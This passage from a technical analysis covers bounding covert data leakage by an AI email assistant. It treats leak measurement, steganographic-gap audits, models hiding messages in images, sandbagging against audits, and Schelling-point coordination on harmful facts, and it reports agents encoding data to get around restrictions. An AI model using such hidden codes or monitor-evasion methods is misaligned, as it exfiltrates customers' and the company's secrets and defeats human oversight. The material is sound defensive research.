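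Both options require a copy of the weights. A company that uses a closed model over the internet has no copy, so it must rely on the provider to run the check. The check must also run before any paraphrasing or conversion to canonical form, because it needs the exact tokens the model produced.

The check doesn't lower the ceiling for the other senders, so the company still needs the form or another limit on what can go out. But it makes tests of how well the model can hide messages more useful, because it limits what a server with a better encoding program could add.

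## Measuring what a particular model leaks

A company may also want to know how much its own model can leak past its defenses, which takes an experiment. The result is a lower bound. If testers get three bits per email through, an attacker can leak at least three, and possibly more, because the testers may have used the wrong code or decoder.

### Planting random secrets

The direct test has four steps:

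1. The testers draw a random secret and put it in the agent's files.
2. The agent drafts an email that hides the secret, using the best code the testers can devise.
3. The draft passes through every defense the company uses.
4. A decoder that knows the code guesses the secret from the email that comes out.

After many trials, the testers count how often each secret led to each guess and calculate the mutual information from these counts. Metere tested the egress monitor this way with 15 hiding programs and matching decoders. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) uses the same measure for colluding agents, comparing the message one agent meant to send with the message its partner decoded.

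Suppose the agent hides one bit per email by including a certain phrase for a 1 and leaving it out for a 0, and the paraphraser deletes the phrase half the time. In 1,000 test emails, the counts might be:

| | Decoder guesses 0 | Decoder guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Secret is 1 | 250 | 250 |

With each count divided by 1,000 to give a probability, the formula

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

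gives 0.31 bits per email, or 6.2 bits a day. That is more than twice the 2.8 bits a day that the company can allow if it replaces its key every 90 days.

A test cannot measure a leak larger than the secret it plants. An agent able to hide 270 bits in an email would show at most one bit in this test, so the testers also need to plant longer secrets.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

A common shortcut estimates the leak from the decoder's accuracy a alone, as 1 − H(a), where H(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. The decoder above is right 75% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.19 bits instead of 0.31. The shortcut assumes that the decoder misreads zeros and ones equally often, but this decoder never misreads a zero.

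The shortcut also reports a leak when nothing gets through. Suppose the mail system always deletes the phrase, so the decoder guesses 0 every time. If 480 of the 1,000 random secrets happen to be 0, its accuracy is 48% and the shortcut gives a leak of 0.0012 bits. Any accuracy other than 50% gives a positive result, and 1,000 random bits split exactly in half only about one time in 40. Calculating the leak from the joint counts gives exactly zero, because the decoder made the same guess whatever the secret was.

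Metere found accuracies of about 48% for several text channels that the monitor had closed and 51.6% for others. The shortcut would have given about a thousandth of a bit for each channel, while the joint counts gave zero.

That exact zero depends on a decoder that always gives the same answer. If the decoder guesses at random instead, some of its guesses will match the secrets by luck, and the joint counts will usually show a small leak too. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the average size of this error as approximately

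(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n,

where r is the number of possible secrets, s the number of possible guesses and n the number of trials. The result is in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. For one-bit secrets and 1,000 trials, the error averages 0.0007 bits.

Metere subtracts this amount, a step called the Miller–Madow correction, and sets any negative result to zero. But the correction removes only the average error, so with a decoder that guesses at random, about a third of closed channels would still appear to leak slightly.

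### How many trials a small leak needs

To tell a small leak from luck, the testers need to know how large an estimate a closed channel can produce. Bâ connects the average error to Wilks' theorem, a standard result in statistics. For a closed channel, 2n times the uncorrected estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With 1,000 one-bit secrets, a closed channel gives an estimate above 0.0048 bits only 1% of the time, so the testers should treat anything smaller as possible luck.

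The same theory gives the number of trials needed to detect a leak of a given size. The table assumes a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 90% chance of detecting a real leak, and a decoder that misreads zeros and ones equally often.

| Leak per planted bit | Decoder's accuracy | Planted bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 68% | about 110 |
| 0.01 bits | 56% | about 1,100 |
| 0.001 bits | 52% | about 11,000 |
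| 0.0001 bits | 50.6% | about 110,000 |

A leak of 2.8 bits a day is 0.14 bits per email. If the code is known, only about 80 test emails, with one planted bit in each, would usually be enough to detect a leak of this size.

The problem is worse for longer secrets. A ten-bit secret has 1,024 possible values, so a table of secrets and guesses has about a million cells. After 1,000 trials, almost every non-empty cell would contain a count of one. Each secret would then seem to lead to its own guess, and a decoder guessing at random would appear to receive about 8.3 of the ten bits.

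The Miller–Madow correction makes this worse because it would subtract 755 bits. Testers who then changed the negative result to zero would report no leak even if the decoder had recovered every secret. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem in neural networks. When there were many outcomes relative to the number of samples, the correction turned an average estimate of 2.6 bits into −1.2 bits. Other corrections also failed, but their results were not as obviously impossible.

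*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that entropy estimates based on simple counts become reliable only when the samples far outnumber the possible outcomes. Measuring how much of a ten-bit secret leaks would therefore take many millions of test emails. Better estimators would reduce that number only about tenfold for a table of this size.

Testers can avoid the large table by scoring each bit of the secret separately and adding up the scores. If the bits are independent, the true total cannot exceed the leak, so it is a valid lower bound, though it may be much too low. For example, an email that reveals only whether two secret bits are equal leaks one full bit, but a guess about either bit alone is right only half the time, so the true total is zero.

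Testers can also compare the estimate with controls. Ghanem proposes setting the alarm threshold from runs with no collusion, because estimates of mutual information are unreliable in small samples. For the email test, the testers can pair each secret with the guess from a different trial and repeat the calculation. A decoder guessing at random would score about 8.3 bits on both the real and the shuffled pairs, and the matching scores would show that it had learned nothing.

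None of these methods can rule out a rare leak of the whole key. Suppose the testers plant 1,000 random 256-bit keys and the decoder recovers none of them. They can be 95% confident only that it recovers fewer than about three in 1,000 keys. A three-in-1,000 chance of recovering the whole key is a min-entropy leakage of nearly 248 bits. Lowering that bound to 16 bits would take more than 2^240 trials, so the company has to bound the leakage by counting the possible messages.

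### When the decoder is the wrong one

By the data-processing inequality, the decoder's guess cannot contain more information about the secret than the email does. A poor decoder or a poor code can only make the estimate too low.

In Metere's image tests, one version of the monitor rounded each color value to 128 levels. A decoder that read the lowest bit of each value was then right 50% of the time, so that channel appeared to be closed. But when the sender hid the message one bit higher, the decoder recovered all of it despite the same rounding, so Metere settled on 64 levels. The 15 hiding programs are meant as a starting set, which each company should extend with the methods its own attackers are likely to use.

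To get a useful lower bound on the leak, testers should give the sender and decoder everything the specification gives the attacker, and report the largest leak they find. If they try 100 useless codes using a test with a 1% false alarm rate, on average one will seem to work, so they need to retest the best code on new emails.

### Looking for a code nobody knows

A tampered or misaligned model may use a code that the testers have never seen and have no decoder for. If the model hides its messages well enough, the emails also contain no statistical clues. Anwar and colleagues suggest looking at what readers can do with a message. Someone who hides information usually wants a reader to use it, so a reader who knows the code should do better at some task than an equally capable reader who doesn't.

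They call the reader that may know the code the receiver, and the trusted reader that doesn't know it the sentinel. Both are usually language models. Each does the task with and without the message, and the improvement is the message's usable information for that reader:

I(reader) = U(with the message) − U(without it).

U is the best average score that this type of reader can achieve, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on the reader's abilities. Encrypting a file doesn't change its mutual information with the original for someone who has the key and unlimited computing power, but a reader without the key may get no usable information from it.

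The steganographic gap is I(receiver) − I(sentinel). Dividing it by I(receiver) gives the normalized gap:

1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver).

A normalized gap of zero means that the message helps both readers equally. If it is one, the message helps only the receiver.

In the coin-flip experiment, one model used two code words for heads and two for tails. Reading its own coded reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel model that knew only two of the four words gained 37 points from the same reasoning. The normalized gap was therefore 1 − 37/52 = 0.29, so 29% of the benefit was available only to the model that knew the whole code. With a sentinel that had learned none of the words, the gap was 0.92.

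The gap can differ even when the sentinel lacks the same number of code words. It was 0.29 in one case where the sentinel lacked two words, and 0.70 in another, where the sentinel knew no code words and read the reasoning of a model that used only two. Testers therefore have to measure how much a particular sentinel understands.

A company can treat a large gap as a warning that a code may exist, but the gap doesn't measure how many bits the code can carry. Anwar and colleagues point out that one hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles the answer, while a long hidden message produces almost none if it doesn't help with the task.

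### What changes the gap

Anwar and colleagues checked whether the gap grows as a message becomes harder for the sentinel to read. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct worked through mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and coin flips. The receiver saw the model's reasoning in plain English, but the sentinel saw a version with some words disguised by a simple letter-substitution cipher. As the share of disguised words rose from none to all, the gap rose smoothly from zero to one.

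A smaller sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher. It was worse at the problems to begin with, so the reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver. A positive gap can also appear without any code if the sentinel is too weak to follow the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several sentinels. If the gap remains with very capable ones, a code is a more likely explanation.

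Another experiment was closer to the case of the email assistant because the hidden information was a secret. GPT-4.1 wrote programs with a concealed feature that a secret input would activate, and it wrote its reasoning in a cipher it had learned in training. The readers tried to recover the secret input from the reasoning. GPT-4.1's advantage over every sentinel grew with its training in the cipher. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family can partly read each other's codes.

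The gap also shrank when Anwar and colleagues made two Qwen sentinels think for longer about the coin-flip code. The sentinels then worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails.

The choice of task can hide a code. The letter cipher left digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use the numbers to solve mathematics problems, and the gap stayed near zero. For the same texts, the gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested, because those remarks were in words, which the cipher did change.

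### When the gap test works

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the test. The auditor must be able to intercept a message and show it to both readers. The auditor must also be able to observe what the readers do with it without causing real-world harm. Finally, the hidden information must affect the readers' performance during the test.

The email assistant meets the first condition because the mail system logs everything it sends. The second is harder to meet because the company cannot run tests on an unknown outsider. The company can use another copy of the assistant's model as the receiver, which makes sense if the model invented the code or learned it in training and can read it. But if someone who controls the server encodes the messages with their own program and key, the copy can extract no more from them than the sentinel can, so the measured gap is zero however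 much leaks.

The third condition fails when a leak matters only later. An email might contain an instruction for another copy of the model to behave differently next month, without helping that copy with anything today. Both readers would do equally well on the test, so the gap would again be zero. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their method.

Planting a secret makes it easier to choose a task, since the auditor can ask both readers to name the secret, but this direct question can miss a leak. In the loan experiment, the summaries did not help either model name an applicant's nationality, although both models could predict the loan decision from them. Because nationality determined the decision in that data, anyone who knew the rule could have guessed nationality from the prediction just as accurately.

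The same experiment shows that a leak can occur without a positive gap. The tone of the summaries helped the sentinel predict the decision more than it helped the receiver, and the normalized gap was −1. Anwar and colleagues do not count such an open code as steganography, but it would still let a secret out of the company if the approver failed to notice it. An auditor who plants secrets should therefore also check whether the emails help the sentinel guess them.

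A dishonest receiver can try to defeat the test by doing badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have to match the sentinel's performance closely, because ignoring the message would look suspicious. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. Even without deliberate underperformance, the test can miss a code if the auditor fails to get the best performance out of the receiver, or suggest a code that doesn't exist if the sentinel underperforms.

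### Tests that train another model

Anthropic has looked for codes in a model's reasoning by training other models on it. In Anwar and colleagues' description, researchers collect reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of the original base model on the reasoning itself and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the wording may have contained useful information that paraphrasing removed. Anwar and colleagues write that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported testing for this kind of hidden reasoning.

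Neither result is easy to interpret. The two copies may perform equally well even if there is a code, either because it survived paraphrasing, as codes based on content often do, or because the base model needed more examples to learn it. Paraphrasing can also create a difference where there is no code, by deleting an honest step in the reasoning or by producing text that is harder to learn from. Anwar and colleagues say the test's developer acknowledged that both paraphrasing and training could distort the results.

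Anthropic's test works without a sentinel that can do the task as well as the receiver, but it needs a paraphraser that removes the code and nothing else. The steganographic gap does not rely on a paraphraser, so it can in principle detect codes that survive paraphrasing. Neither test directly measures how much confidential information leaves a company, because reasoning can help a model solve problems without containing secrets, and an email can reveal a key without helping anyone solve a problem.

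*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani et al., December 2026) examines whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning, using evidence from transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Capability matters more than past behavior for a leakage bound, because a model that has never hidden anything may start when it has a reason to. But the capability studied is encoded reasoning, and a model that is poor at that could still copy a planted secret into an email.

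### What models can do unaided

In 2025, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al.) found that leading models could not hide even short messages from a monitor without help, but could if they had a private workspace and could agree on a code beforehand. In February 2026, *NEST* found that leading models could reason in code only in the simplest ways, such as acrostics, and only on toy counting tasks. It concluded that companies did not yet need to monitor agents for hidden messages, but should keep testing because the models were improving.

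By October 2026, a model could hide a message in an image and another model could often read it, without a code agreed in advance. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages, each in its own image. Fable chose the code itself. A new session of the same model then saw only the finished image and had to determine whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

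Dellinger (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. With only 50 images, the difference could be due to chance. In 33 of the images, Fable used the same basic method, representing letters by the heights of a row of objects. Its most common scene was a city skyline at night. This consistency probably made the messages easier to read. Astra tended to hide messages in other ways, including Morse code and acrostics.

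The 40 stars in one picture spelled out a 40-character sentence. If each star can stand for any of 26 letters or a space, 40 stars can carry about 190 bits, and 54 stars would be enough for the company's 256-bit key. An employee who approved the picture would see an ordinary night sky over a lake.

These abilities also matter outside tests. Dellinger notes that OpenAI's agents had encoded information in images to get around restrictions before they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The email assistant's specification avoids this risk by banning attachments, and the October results are a good reason to keep the ban. Those results do not show how much a model can hide in a 200-word email, because text gives it different choices than images do.

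Models have also become good at breaking unfamiliar codes. In August 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5.1 had solved a roughly 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes without help. The cipher consisted of only 64 numbers and had appeared on a codebreaking expert's list of the top 50 unsolved encrypted messages.

### AI readers as reviewers

If a model can read another model's hidden messages, a company could use it to review outgoing email. It would not get tired after 50 drafts, and it could spend far longer on each than a person would. Fable spent 44 minutes on the old cipher. At that rate, one model could check 20 emails a day in less than 15 hours.

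A reviewer like this is most useful when the receiver also has to guess the code, because both then see the same text and start with the same knowledge. A code obvious enough for the receiver to guess may also be obvious to the reviewer. Roger and Greenblatt's rough formula for the average leak is nq(1 − q). If the receiver and the reviewer each read 88% of messages, as Astra did, and fail independently, a 190-bit message would leak about 20 bits on average instead of 167. If they were copies of the same model, they would probably fail on many of the same messages, and even less would get through.

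The 88% figure is probably too high for everyday review, because the models in the October test were looking for a message and could run programs. Dellinger reports that a user had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they found the message in the example with the stars. A reviewer told to look for hidden messages in every email may also find some that aren't there, so a company would have to measure the reviewer's false alarm rate on innocent emails. As with any decoder, failing to find a message doesn't prove there is none.

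A shared key removes the reviewer's advantage, because the receiver no longer has to guess the code while the reviewer still does. Against a perfectly secure method, thinking longer does not help the reviewer. If the hidden message is itself random, like the company's key, decoding the email with any wrong key also gives a random-looking string, so the reviewer cannot tell which string is right.

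Whether a reviewer can decode hidden messages therefore depends partly on where the key came from. If an outsider put it in a customer's message, the company has a copy in its log, and a reviewer that reads incoming messages may find it and decode the emails. This fails if the outsider sent a public key, which can encrypt a message but not decrypt it, although the assistant would probably need to run a program to use one. Reading customers' messages also exposes the reviewer to planted instructions. If the key is in the model's weights or on a compromised server, the reviewer can't find it in the mail, so its failure to find a hidden message gives the company no reason to lower the ceiling.

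## From bits to harm

When fixed rules fill in most of the form, the email assistant can leak at most 82 bits a day. Whether that is too much depends on how many emails go out while a secret still matters, and on how much damage leaking part of it can do.

### Adding up over many emails

With 17 possible texts per email, two emails have 17² = 289 possible combinations, and a day's 20 emails have 17^20, which gives the 82 bits. The agent may base each email on earlier ones and on customers' replies, but it still sends one of those 17^20 sequences. Mestel (2019) proves in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that if the system in such a two-way exchange is deterministic, the most that can leak is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the receiver could see while following one strategy.

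Some defenses do involve chance, such as a paraphraser that makes random choices. For these, Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, provide a suitable rule. Maximal leakage is

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ p(y | x).

For each possible email y, the formula takes the secret x that makes y most likely, then adds up these probabilities. If the email does not depend on the secret, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. The sum can never exceed the number of possible emails. Maximal leakage is at least as large as mutual information, and it also limits min-entropy leakage about anything that someone could work out from the files. Esposito and colleagues prove that over n emails

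L(total) ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ,

where each k is a limit on one email's leakage that holds whatever the earlier emails were. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) proves a similar rule for leakage about one chosen secret.

Per-message limits that depend on what happened earlier may not add up to a limit on the total leak. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the sender has two possible messages and, to avoid suspicion, must send one two thirds of the time and the other one third. Each message comes with a new random secret bit. One message can reveal at most 0.459 bits, but two can reveal 1.394 bits if the sender knows both secret bits beforehand, and 1.099 if it learns them one at a time. Both totals are more than twice 0.459 because the second message can also carry information about the first secret bit. Counting the possible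 messages gives a limit of one bit per message, or two bits in total, which holds in both cases.

Adding up leaks can also greatly overestimate the total, as Smith's yes-or-no questions showed. Mestel proves that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the leak grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the exchange. An agent that could choose only which day to send a single notice would leak about 10 bits over 1,000 days. The email form allows a new choice every time, so its leak can keep growing by 82 bits a day.

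### How a noisy channel delivers a long secret

Errors slow a leak but don't necessarily stop it. Suppose the agent can get one hidden bit per email past a paraphraser, and the receiver reads it correctly three times in four. The simplest way to correct the errors is to repeat each bit. If the agent sends every bit of the 256-bit key 41 times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the whole key arrives intact about 93% of the time. That takes 10,496 emails, or 525 days. A company that replaces its key every 90 days would have replaced it five times by then.

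A better code makes each hidden bit depend on many bits of the key, for example by indicating whether a certain group of them contains an odd or even number of ones. The receiver then looks for the key that agrees with the most hidden bits. A wrong bit does little harm because the correct ones outweigh it. By Shannon's theorem, each hidden bit can carry at most 0.19 bits of information at this error rate. The best codes therefore need slightly more than 1,360 emails, or 68 days, to leak the key, which is within its 90-day lifetime.

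The receiver may not need the whole key, because someone who can test a trillion candidates needs about 40 fewer bits. A company should therefore keep the total that could leak during the key's lifetime well below the key's size.

### Which secrets a bound protects

The table shows how long five kinds of secret would take to leak. The date is a birthday in the past 100 years, the customer list has 10,000 names and addresses of about 100 bits each, and the model weights take up 1 TB. The free-text rate is the illustrative one bit per token, and the paraphrased-text rate comes from Roger and Greenblatt's tests.

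| Secret | Size in bits | Free text (5,400 bits a day) | Paraphrased text (72 bits a day) | Form (82 bits a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no fact | 1 | Under a day (1 email) | Under a day (1 email) | Under a day (1 email) |
| Date | 15.2 | Under a day (1 email) | Under a day (5 emails) | Under a day (4 emails) |
| Key | 256 | Under a day (1 email) | 3.6 days | 3.1 days |
| Customer list | 1 million | 185 days | 38 years | 33 years |
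| Model weights | 8 trillion | 4 million years | 300 million years | 270 million years |

Only the form's column is based on a ceiling. The ceiling for approval alone is 89,700 bits a day, and at that rate the customer list could leak in 11 days.

The number of bits an attacker needs can also shrink. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compressing a model's weights makes them easier to steal. Even if the weights were compressed a hundredfold, leaking them through the form would still take 2.7 million years. But a rival who already knew the customers' names would need far fewer than a million bits to complete the list.

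To decide whether a secret is safe, the company has to compare the secret's size with the number of bits that can leak while it is still valuable. If the customer list is valuable for two years, the agent can leak about 60,000 bits of it through the form, or 6%. Most of the list is safe, but the agent could choose to leak the 600 customers whose details are worth most.

A leak of b bits can multiply a receiver's expected payoff by at most 2^b, whatever the receiver is trying to achieve. Mestel describes this result, which is known as the "miracle" theorem. The limit protects the key, which is almost impossible to guess, but a receiver may already have an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact, and a single bit can then make the answer certain. The theorem also assumes that a wrong guess carries no penalty. An investor who would lose money by acting on a false rumor may do nothing until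 one bit confirms it, and then make a large profit.

### Why a small leak can do great harm

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leaked bits need not limit harm when sender and receiver can both reason about what to communicate. An ordinary program that leaks at random doesn't select a customer's credit score over a fragment of their address, but a strategic sender can search the files for the short fact that would do the most damage and use its few bits to send it.

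The receiver has to know which fact the bits refer to. Schroeder de Witt points to common knowledge, which can supply a Schelling point, an option that people choose without discussion because they expect others to choose it too. If both agents recognize that a borrower's likelihood of default is the most valuable fact in a loan file, the sender doesn't have to name that fact. It only has to send whether default is likely, which may take one bit.

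Finding a victim can take almost as few bits. Suppose one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, and the receiver wants to expose any one customer who has it. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on 289 customers, such as the first 289 in alphabetical order. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them has the diagnosis, and two emails from the form can identify which one.

Pandey and colleagues tested how reliably an agent can send a chosen fact. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read invented incident records and write messages directing each incident to one of 16 routes. By choosing among 16 drafts of each message, the sender could signal a private yes-or-no entry in the record. A decoder without a secret key recovered the entry from all 8,192 test messages. Routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

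A monitor that knew the method ranked a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one only 64.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 16 messages to compare, it succeeded 97.2% of the time. Monitoring can therefore expose a long leak of this kind, but it may miss a leaked diagnosis, which takes only one message.

One objection is that choosing what to send is just efficient coding, which channel capacity already allows for. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the limit on bits still holds, but says it no longer supports a conclusion about harm. A second objection is that existing theories also weigh leaks by their value to an attacker, as the "miracle" theorem does. Schroeder de Witt replies that the analyst normally specifies that value in advance, while strategic agents can decide it after reading the files. The theorem covers every possible payoff, including one the agents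 choose later, but its limit is too high to be useful for a fact that is easy to guess.

### When a limit on bits does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a leakage bound supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they need to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

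The email company cannot rule out that the sender is strategic. Whoever planted the instructions, trained a code into the model or took over the server has probably decided what to steal, and a misaligned model may be able to decide for itself.

A model can reveal a small secret even when it is trying to keep it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. They then made harmless, unrelated requests and trained programs to guess the number from the answers. At best, they recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and 82% of four-digit numbers. They suggest that models avoid using the number they are protecting, so its absence helps reveal it. They guessed 64% of the digits correctly when Opus 4.6 had a detailed confidentiality policy, but only 5% when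 it had a short instruction. Because the outsider chooses the questions in this attack, the model can leak the number without acting strategically.

It is no easier to prevent the sender and receiver from settling on a harmful fact. Planted instructions can specify the fact, and the email specification allows the receiver to write to the assistant. Only a misaligned model with no prearranged accomplice would have to rely on common knowledge. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converged on the same obvious choices in coordination games. Those results make this kind of coordination plausible, but the studies did not test whether a model and an outsider would pick the same fact from a confidential file.

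The form can meet the remaining condition, on capacity, for some secrets. If the company replaces its key every day, at most 82 of the 256 bits can leak before the key changes. But if one customer in a hundred has a diagnosis, whether a particular customer has it carries only 0.08 bits of entropy, and a choice between two emails can carry a full bit. Schroeder de Witt concludes that the company would have to remove the channel to protect such facts, because narrowing it would not help.

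Pandey and colleagues nearly eliminated the leak in the routing task by replacing every message with a standard form that contained only the route. The sender could then signal the private entry only by choosing a wrong route. They prove that if the entry is equally likely to be yes or no for every correct route, the leak in bits per message is at most twice the share of wrong routes, even when the sender and receiver share a key. With 1.4% of routes wrong, the limit was 0.028 bits per message, which would let a receiver guess the entry correctly at most about 60% of the time.

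This works because each incident has one correct route. If a complaint had several acceptable replies, the agent could still signal by choosing among them. The limit covers only one yes-or-no entry. A longer secret could leak faster, because the agent can also choose which wrong route to use.

### The small message criterion

Security researchers had noticed decades earlier that a leak can be dangerous even if its long-run rate is low. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that sends bits without error but takes twice as long to send each bit as the one before. The first four bits take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, so a four-bit message arrives after 15 units and an n-bit message after 2^n − 1. The rate, n/(2^n − 1), approaches zero as n grows, so the channel has zero capacity. A channel that sent 100 bits at the start and then only noise would also have zero capacity,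 even though those 100 bits would already have done the damage.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies what a system may leak in terms of the message's length, the time it takes, and how accurately it arrives. They gave no standard values but suggested stricter limits for more sensitive data.

For the company's key, a security team might worry about 256 bits arriving with almost no errors within 90 days. For a diagnosis, it might worry about one bit arriving at any time in the customer's life, even with errors. If yes and no are equally likely, a receiver who is right 75% of the time has gained only 0.19 bits, but that might be enough for an insurer to refuse cover.

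The form's ceiling applies from the first email, so it avoids the weakness that Moskowitz and Kang found in capacity. An average such as 3 bits per kilobyte has that weakness. Moskowitz and Kang's criterion still requires someone to decide which short messages would be harmful. Schroeder de Witt's argument is a reason to start with the most damaging fact in the files, since a capable sender would do the same.

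### Large, replaceable and withheld secrets

Bounds still work well for secrets that are useless in small pieces. In a 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, it expects these limits will eventually make them very difficult to steal undetected. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes that emails and source code are too small to protect this way. It gives about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the data center in person.

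A company can also make a key too large to leak. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, designed encryption with a very long key, which takes up storage but hardly slows the system down. Each use depends on a short subkey made from bits of the long one. If the long key were 1 GB, an agent leaking the 89,700 bits a day that approval alone allows could leak only 0.1% of it in 90 days. However, the agent must not be able to calculate the subkey for a particular file, because that subkey would fit in one free-text email.

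Replacing a key, like enlarging it, works because the thief runs out of time. In *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues (2010) designed an encryption scheme whose secret key the owner can refresh without changing the matching public key, so nobody else needs to know. The scheme stays secure however much leaks in total, as long as the amount leaked between refreshes stays below a limit.

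Nobody can replace a leaked date of birth or diagnosis. A yes-or-no fact can also leave in the first email, whereas a theft that lasts days or weeks gives a security team time to step in, as Rinberg and colleagues point out.

The best protection for such facts is to keep them from the agent. Telling the agent to keep them secret is a poor substitute, as Fairoze and colleagues' results show. In another test, they planted instructions in a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 and recovered a nine-digit Social Security number in about 74% of trials, although the assistant never revealed the number when they asked for it directly. Nine digits amount to 30 bits, which the email form could leak in eight emails.

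Removing a diagnosis from the files may not be enough if the assistant can infer it from prescriptions or appointments. The company can reduce this risk by starting a new session for each email and giving the assistant only the record of the customer who wrote in. An outsider who poses as a customer then can't use the assistant to learn about other customers. But the assistant can't answer a question about a late payment without knowing that the payment is late. Schroeder de Witt's argument still holds for small facts like this that the assistant needs for its work.

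### A worked bound

The statement below is for a company that uses the form with fixed rules, replaces its key every day and keeps medical records away from the assistant.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Any of the four kinds of sender; a receiver who shares its code, reads every email and can write to the assistant |
| Possible texts | 16 prepared messages and one fixed reply, with rules filling in every other field |
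| Other conditions | The mail system controls recipients, timing and format; the assistant cannot change the data that the rules use; employees write all other replies without its help |
| Key replacement | After each day's emails go out, the company installs a new random key and deletes the old one, including any copy in the assistant's notes |
| Limit per email | log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits |
| Limit over the key's lifetime | 20 × 4.09 = 82 bits |
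| Limit over two years | 730 × 82 = about 60,000 bits |
| Protected: the key | The receiver's chance of naming it in one guess is at most 1 in 2^174 |
| Protected: the customer list as a whole | At most 6% can leak in two years |
| Not protected: small facts in files the assistant can read | One email can reveal four yes-or-no facts, and four emails can reveal a date of birth |
| Not protected: chosen parts of the customer list | The assistant could leak the details of the 600 most valuable customers |
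| Outside the bound | Medical records, unless the assistant can infer their contents from other files; shared hardware, web searches, other tools and leaks by employees |
| When to recalculate | Whenever the company adds a message, a field or a recipient, or keeps a key for longer; if the assistant filled in every field, the limit would be 371 bits a day and the key would no longer be safe |
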